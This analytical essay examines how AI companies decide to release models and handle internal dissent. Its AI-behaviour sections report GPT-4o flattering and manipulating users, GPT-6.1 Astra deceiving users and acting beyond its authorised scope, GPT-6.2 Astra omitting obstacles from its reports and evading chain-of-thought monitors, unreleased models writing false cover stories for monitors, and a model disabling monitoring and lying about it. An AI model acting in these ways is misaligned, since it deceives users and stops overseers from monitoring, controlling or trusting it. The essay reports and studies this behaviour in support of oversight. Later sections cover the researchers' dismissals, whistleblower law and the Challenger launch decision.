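OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the company scores each of the model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and user ratings can encourage it because people often like agreement.

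Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

### Four checks and no test for flattery

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
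| Offline tests | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | OpenAI reports no failure |
| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

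OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned this work into a test that updates had to pass before release. The hands-on testers did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24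 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### What the testers' doubts were worth

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used similar ratings to help judge the trial. A model that flattered users would probably have passed, as would one that had really improved. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown which kind of model OpenAI had built.

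The testers' unease was vague, but it was a reaction to the behaviour that turned out to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would be uneasy about 40 faulty updates and 190 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have about a 17% chance of being faulty, compared with 5% for updates overall. If flattering updates and sound ones do equally well in user trials, a good trial result would not change that 17%. A company could reasonably launch many products with a one in six chance of a fault, but with 500 million weekly users and only a few days' delay at stake, it made sense to find out what the testers had noticed before launching this one.

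They could have measured whether the doubt was justified. One simple test is to ask a model each question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match. Researchers had published such tests by 2023.

The real figures could be less favourable to the testers than those in the example. OpenAI wrote its account after it knew the outcome, and people tend to forget doubts about launches that go well. OpenAI didn't report how many testers were uneasy, how many were not, or how often testers had worried about harmless updates. It may not have known these figures itself, as it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It could find out by asking testers to record before each launch what they expect to go wrong and how confident they are, and then checking their predictions.

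Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to give automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI's rules made this likely. The company could block a launch over a failed safety test, but those tests mostly concerned malicious users, and here the user was the person at risk. It also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. No rule specified how much unease among testers should block a launch.

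### The rules OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process in May 2025:

- It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
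- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change is the most important, because good scores on other measures would no longer outweigh a concern that nobody had measured. But OpenAI did not say how serious a concern had to be or who would judge it. It also did not promise testers a reply, which a formal dissent procedure would require. If OpenAI ignored a tester again, outsiders would probably learn of it only from the tester or another apology.

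OpenAI did well to admit and explain its error. The episode also partly supports its belief in learning from release, since the company noticed the problem within two days and could reverse it. However, the users who supplied the evidence had not agreed to take part in a test, and some were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Most of the details come from the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and from its account of OpenAI's internal tests.

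| What is public | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done | Jain, on the record |
| It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI's statement to the Associated Press |
| It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations | Jain, as reported by the Journal |
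| It was more deceptive, carried on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this was unsafe | The Journal's account, repeated by other outlets |
| The names of the two evaluations, the scores and the pass mark | Apparently unpublished |

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain most fully. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, covers the statement given to the Associated Press. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse.

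Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while keeping within its permitted limits. Such persistence helps an agent get past a software bug, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a permission the user has withheld.

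The two cases seem to have a similar cause. In both, OpenAI's models got better at something users want and worse at something users might not notice. By 2026, though, OpenAI had tests for the side effect. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the model then on sale, lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI therefore had a baseline for detecting a decline, although nobody outside the company knows whether the two failed evaluations were among these tests.

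The decision was apparently not a direct response to an accident with GPT-6.1 Astra itself. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it had postponed the release to gain time to meet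 its safety criteria. It had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI thus gave up one version and about seven weeks, much less than "cancelled" might suggest.

### Where the bar was

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes it harder to tell what standard OpenAI had applied. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

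OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a weakness in the same area. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions may be rarer or less serious, and OpenAI did not report that the model had become worse at staying within its scope. But OpenAI appears to have published no system card for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't compare the two models.

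Companies usually publish system cards only for models they release, so the public has the least evidence about the models that failed. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a single page that names the two evaluations and gives the pass marks, when it set them, and the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Rivals would probably gain little from that information.

Even those scores would need careful interpretation, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, which is plausible if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

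### What one withheld model can tell an outsider

The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a flagship product with a planned launch date. OpenAI also had little to gain from inventing the reason it gave, since companies don't like to say that their newest model deceives people more than the last one. Beaumont adds that the company's researchers had voiced the concerns. If so, people inside the company objected and succeeded, though it isn't public how they did it or who disagreed.

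But OpenAI had other reasons to wait, since announcing a more deceptive agent that month would have been very awkward. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman had just joined calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and cited Altman's call for a slowdown in support.

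There were commercial reasons too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings. An agent that exceeds its instructions could damage a customer's business and expose OpenAI to lawsuits. OpenAI also had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reported that the company upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference. The conference opened the day after the Astra announcement.

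Giving up seven weeks was still a sacrifice for OpenAI, which was competing closely with Anthropic. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI advertised it as scoring higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

OpenAI could have had all these motives at once, because an agent that misreports its work is both unsafe and a bad product. Internal records could show how much safety mattered on its own. Politics would explain much less of the decision if OpenAI had set the pass mark before the tests and its safety staff had recommended holding the model back before anyone arranged the White House meeting. An embedded evaluator with access to the records could check those dates in an afternoon.

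An outsider also can't judge from one case how reliable the process is. A strict company would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but so might a lax one that stops only its worst models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many models it released over similar objections. Outsiders would also struggle to discover that a company was too cautious. Users revealed the fault in GPT-4o within two days, but they never had GPT-6.1 Astra, so their experience can't show whether it would have been harmless.

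### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

The dispute soon went beyond one model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be safely released.

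According to the sources, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" in their chain of thought to satisfy human monitors. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option from the Axios report, which was to give outsiders limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics.

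Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Neither reply addresses the charge about executives' motives. IBTimes UK's *Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous To Release Safely* notes that Axios neither named the employees nor reported a response from executives to that charge.

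Mills provides no test records or scores and does not say which model concealed its reasoning, how often, or in what kind of test. Her report is still good evidence of serious disagreement, since more than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented it, but it is much weaker evidence that the models cannot be controlled. Her sources were not a random sample of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and colleagues who saw the same alarming test may all be repeating one observation. Their anonymity is understandable given the risks of speaking up, but it makes their claims harder to check.

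OpenAI's published card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already on sale, gives some support to one part of the staff's account. It reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Staff say that stronger unreleased models do the same, which would continue a trend that OpenAI has acknowledged.

Senior people at OpenAI also shared some of the concern. Two days before the Axios report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits to AI development until they can better understand and monitor their models' behaviour. Altman endorsed the proposal, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would apply. Exame stressed that neither company had announced a general halt to releases at that point.

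Anthropic went further on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved pretraining of its next one from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. Smaller research projects continued.

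Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and had already lost about a third of its first-day value of $2 trillion, so it probably was not delaying its products to please investors. But in the same essay, Amodei argued for federal rules that would also bind his competitors, which would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for Anthropic. Like OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic may have been right about safety and also had something to gain.

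Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, and it applies to the option of never releasing the strongest ones. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Keeping such models private would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but it would not stop the models themselves from attacking outsiders. It would also remove the evidence that comes from public use. METR was more confident in Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and users exposed GPT-4o's flattery in a weekend. Without public use, outsiders would depend much more on what a company's staff and embedded evaluators are free to say.

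## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three say the company's reasons were pretexts, and two of them say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. No outside party appears to have examined the evidence for either account.

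All three knew a lot about matters that outsiders struggle to check. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators after the Hugging Face intrusion. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

### The search for a leak

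The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. These designs threatened developers' ability to read a model's chain of thought, which Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing they should preserve. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says that he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

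On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

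Greenblatt was campaigning against opaque designs, and METR had also contracted him to help analyse the logs from the Hugging Face intrusion. These two roles may explain part of the dispute, because a message to him from Korbak could have been part of Korbak's assigned work, part of a policy campaign, or both.

### Three people and three reasons

The researchers gave their account in posts on X and in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. They published the letter on 8 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces several of the posts. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives the longer version.

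| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment about Signal |
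| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang's case is the hardest to follow. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting work, and its emails appeared in her own inbox with no label to distinguish them from her own. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, it must object to something she did with it, but the company has not said what.

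All three deny leaking to The Information and say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They add that the article hurt their effort to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. OpenAI's public statement of 9 October does not accuse any of them of that leak.

Korbak sometimes talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack, so the company could fairly ask why he also used an app with disappearing messages. He says the setting is a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If any messages have disappeared, neither side can use them to show whether he leaked something.

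### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has broadened its account without making it more specific. In an internal memo that the company says it circulated on 7 October, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not terminate employees for raising concerns. Two days later, it published a note, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. This implies that it does not consider the researchers' conduct a good-faith mistake, which is a serious charge to make without details.

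OpenAI then told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR declined to comment. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that by late October the company was speaking of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

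OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a respectable reason for not telling the public why it dismissed the researchers, but it doesn't explain why the researchers would get no written explanation either, as they say happened. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. OpenAI may be saying little because it fears a lawsuit, but companies often do that whether or not they had good reasons for a dismissal.

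Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the stated reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The timing and the differences seem to prove little. A company that has investigated three people together may tell them at the same moment so that none can warn the others, and people who did different things would hear different reasons. The lack of anything in writing is better evidence for the researchers. If they had clearly broken a clear rule, OpenAI could have named the rule and the breach in a sentence.

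Some evidence also counts against the broadest version of their suspicion. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Although METR got less than it had asked for, a company determined to escape outside scrutiny would have been very unlikely to sign these agreements. OpenAI could still have wanted to punish individuals who had pushed too hard.

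Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved channels, and OpenAI may have enforced it so harshly because it had tired of them. The useful question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee with no history of dissent for the same conduct. The company's records could help to answer it:

- the policies as they stood when the three sent the messages, since OpenAI calls these policies clear and the researchers say the company was developing them in real time;
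- the investigation file, including what OpenAI thinks each person shared;
- the treatment of other staff who had used Signal for work, including any whom the security team called in.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that received the letter, could ask an independent lawyer to compare these records and publish a conclusion without revealing secrets. It does not appear to have announced such a review.

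Wang said the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information in April 2024 that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on the safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The resemblance between the cases is suggestive, but safety researchers consult outsiders more than most employees do, so a strict confidentiality rule would catch more of them even if OpenAI applied it impartially.

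### Questions from Congress and California

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI a letter asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). These are the right questions, but a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply.

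California can ask a court for more. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the state blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company faces. The state's case concerns public safety and consumer protection, so it may never examine why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The researchers could raise that question in court, but none appears to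 have sued by early December.

### The letter's three recommendations

Korbak and colleagues devoted much of their letter to what OpenAI should do next. The company's research leader replied in the internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, but in its public note the company agreed to rather less than they had asked for.

First, they wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to embed evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI announced the four assessors within six weeks but gave them less access than Altman had promised. Apollo, for example, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, according to Inc. Russia.

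Second, they asked OpenAI and its competitors not to pursue developments that make models harder to monitor as long as the companies rely on monitoring for safety. OpenAI agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". If competitors refused, the researchers' version would still require OpenAI to hold back, whereas a company that has agreed only to join a common commitment could wait for the others.

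The concern was well founded, whatever the truth about the dismissals. Pachocki had publicly called the ability to monitor chains of thought "fragile". In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so.

Third, the researchers asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how they may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI replied that critical debates happen every day and that it encourages them, which addresses debate within the company but not whether an engineer may message an evaluator on her own phone. Apollo's November terms partly settle this by restricting its conversations with staff. Clear rules like these would spare staff some guessing, but they also give OpenAI more control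 over what evaluators hear.

### What silence is worth

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the claim. If he is right, the dismissals make it harder for outsiders to judge OpenAI's models, even if the company had good reasons to dismiss the researchers, because staff act on what they believe will happen to them.

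Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of new models have a serious safety problem. Staff object publicly to 60% of the models that have one and to 5% of those that don't, since people sometimes raise false alarms. Now suppose that fear cuts the 60% to 10% and leaves the 5% unchanged.

| Out of 1,000 models | Staff feel free to speak | Staff are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem, staff object | 120 | 20 |
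| Serious problem, staff stay silent | 80 | 180 |
| No serious problem, staff object | 40 | 40 |
| No serious problem, staff stay silent | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of a serious problem when staff are silent | 80 of 840, about 10% | 180 of 940, about 19% |

An outsider who hears no complaints from a company's staff can lower their estimate of the danger from 20% to about 10% if the staff feel free to speak, but barely at all if they are afraid. Intimidating staff therefore also harms the company, which can no longer cite their silence as evidence that its models are safe.

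Fear would probably discourage some false alarms as well. If it reduced them in the same proportion as valid objections, the chance of a serious problem would still be about 18% after silence and, as before, 75% after an objection. If false alarms continued unchanged, as the table assumes, the chance after an objection would be only 33%. So outsiders need to know which staff are afraid. If careful staff stop objecting and reckless staff don't, the remaining objections are less informative too.

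Staff can also object internally without the public knowing. Citing The New York Times, the House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Outsiders did not hear about the warnings at the time, and Constantin adds that OpenAI did not mention them when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

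Even one person who speaks out can give outsiders something to check. Without Kokotajlo, probably nobody outside the two companies would have known to ask about the GPT-4 test in India. Microsoft at first denied his claim about the test, but reversed its position after his report and press scrutiny, according to Senator Warren's office (2024).

### Why those who speak are not typical

A public objection can also mislead outsiders. Suppose that 500 people know about a model that is in fact safe, and that each independently has a 1% chance of objecting publicly. The chance of at least one objection is more than 99%. A single critic at a large company is therefore very weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Independent objections from many people are stronger evidence, as is one person's specific claim that others can check.

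Those who resign are not typical either, since they may be more worried than their colleagues, have better offers elsewhere or have quarrelled with a manager. But their departure makes the remaining staff less representative. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, two of them reportedly fired. Of ten research and policy contributors to a December 2023 safety announcement, only three were still at the company. A survey of the people who stayed would have made OpenAI's staff look more confident than before, even if nobody had changed their mind.

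Two resignations in 2026 show how little evidence departing staff may offer. In February, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could create incentives to manipulate users, who had confided their medical fears and relationship troubles to it. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a letter that "The world is in peril". He suggested that it was hard to make an organisation's values guide its actions. According to WSFL-TV's account, neither disclosed a test result or a safety decision that outsiders could examine.

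Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had far more effect. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and industry leaders soon endorsed the idea of pacing. But he told the Journal that a turning point for him had been METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which was public. People learned from his warning how seriously an insider took the evidence, but much less about what Anthropic's unreleased models could do.

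Departing staff may have no secret evidence, or they may have some that confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing. A company can let former employees criticise it freely and still withhold the facts that would show whether the criticism is right.

### From exit agreements to whistleblower law

Until 2024 OpenAI also restricted the criticism through lifelong non-disparagement clauses, and people who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* reports that OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed but said it had never cancelled anyone's shares for refusing to sign. That is a weak defence, since the threat could deter criticism without being carried out. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

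In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. OpenAI told senators that month that it had notified staff in May of the end of the non-disparagement clauses and had sent another message in July. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline, introduced in March, and to a staff handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency.

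Senator Warren's office then asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether the company had penalised anyone who made one. Outsiders need this kind of information to judge a whistleblowing policy, because its text contains only the company's promises. A hotline may receive no reports because staff have no worries or because they don't trust it.

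OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

California's SB 53 gave some of these promises legal force from January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

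The three researchers may well belong to the group the law protects, but the law probably does not cover their contact with METR and Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority or a manager at OpenAI. It is more likely to cover their internal warnings. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for arguing that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents. To use the law, he would have to show that he had reported a sufficiently specific danger and that his report had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A court applying that test could examine the records the public has not seen.

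Protection under federal law is much less certain. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger even when no law has been broken. That would address one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter from AI company staff. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

Wiblin describes another federal proposal, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. After a public outcry, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state laws. It is unclear whether SB 53's protections for staff would survive such a bill, but without state reporting requirements, outsiders would depend even more on employees who are willing to speak.

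## Formal dissent at NASA, the US nuclear regulator and AI companies

A dissent procedure requires an organization to answer an employee's objection. Whistleblower laws may protect someone who reports a danger, but they don't make the company respond. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, both have dissent procedures and decades of public records on what happened to staff who objected.

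### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint relied on two rubber O-rings for its seal, and rubber stiffens in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, saw the danger the day before the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed from testimony how their objection failed. In a teleconference that evening, the engineer Roger Boisjoly told NASA managers that a cold O-ring would take longer to seal a joint, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past the first ring on both boosters. The forecast for the morning was about 26°F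 (−3°C). Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

The NASA managers objected. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data did not support the limit. He had a point, since soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October.

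Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again and stopped when they saw they were persuading no one. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch. NASA asked whether anyone on the line had further comments, and nobody spoke.

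Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The evidence was too thin to prove either, so the decision depended on which side had to supply the proof, and under the usual rule the same charts would have stopped the launch.

The objection also never reached the people at the top. Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, late that night about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought managers at his level had resolved the matter. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, didn't know that Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard only that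 there had been a concern and that everyone now agreed. He told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

The engineers had been able to object. Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to speak could, and Boisjoly said that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide. But nobody had to answer Boisjoly in writing, and he had no recognised way to take his objection to anyone above the managers.

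### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management.

| | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 100 flights | 1 | 0.001 |
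| Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights | 63% | 0.1% |
| Expected losses in 135 flights, the number NASA eventually made | 1.35 | 0.00135 |

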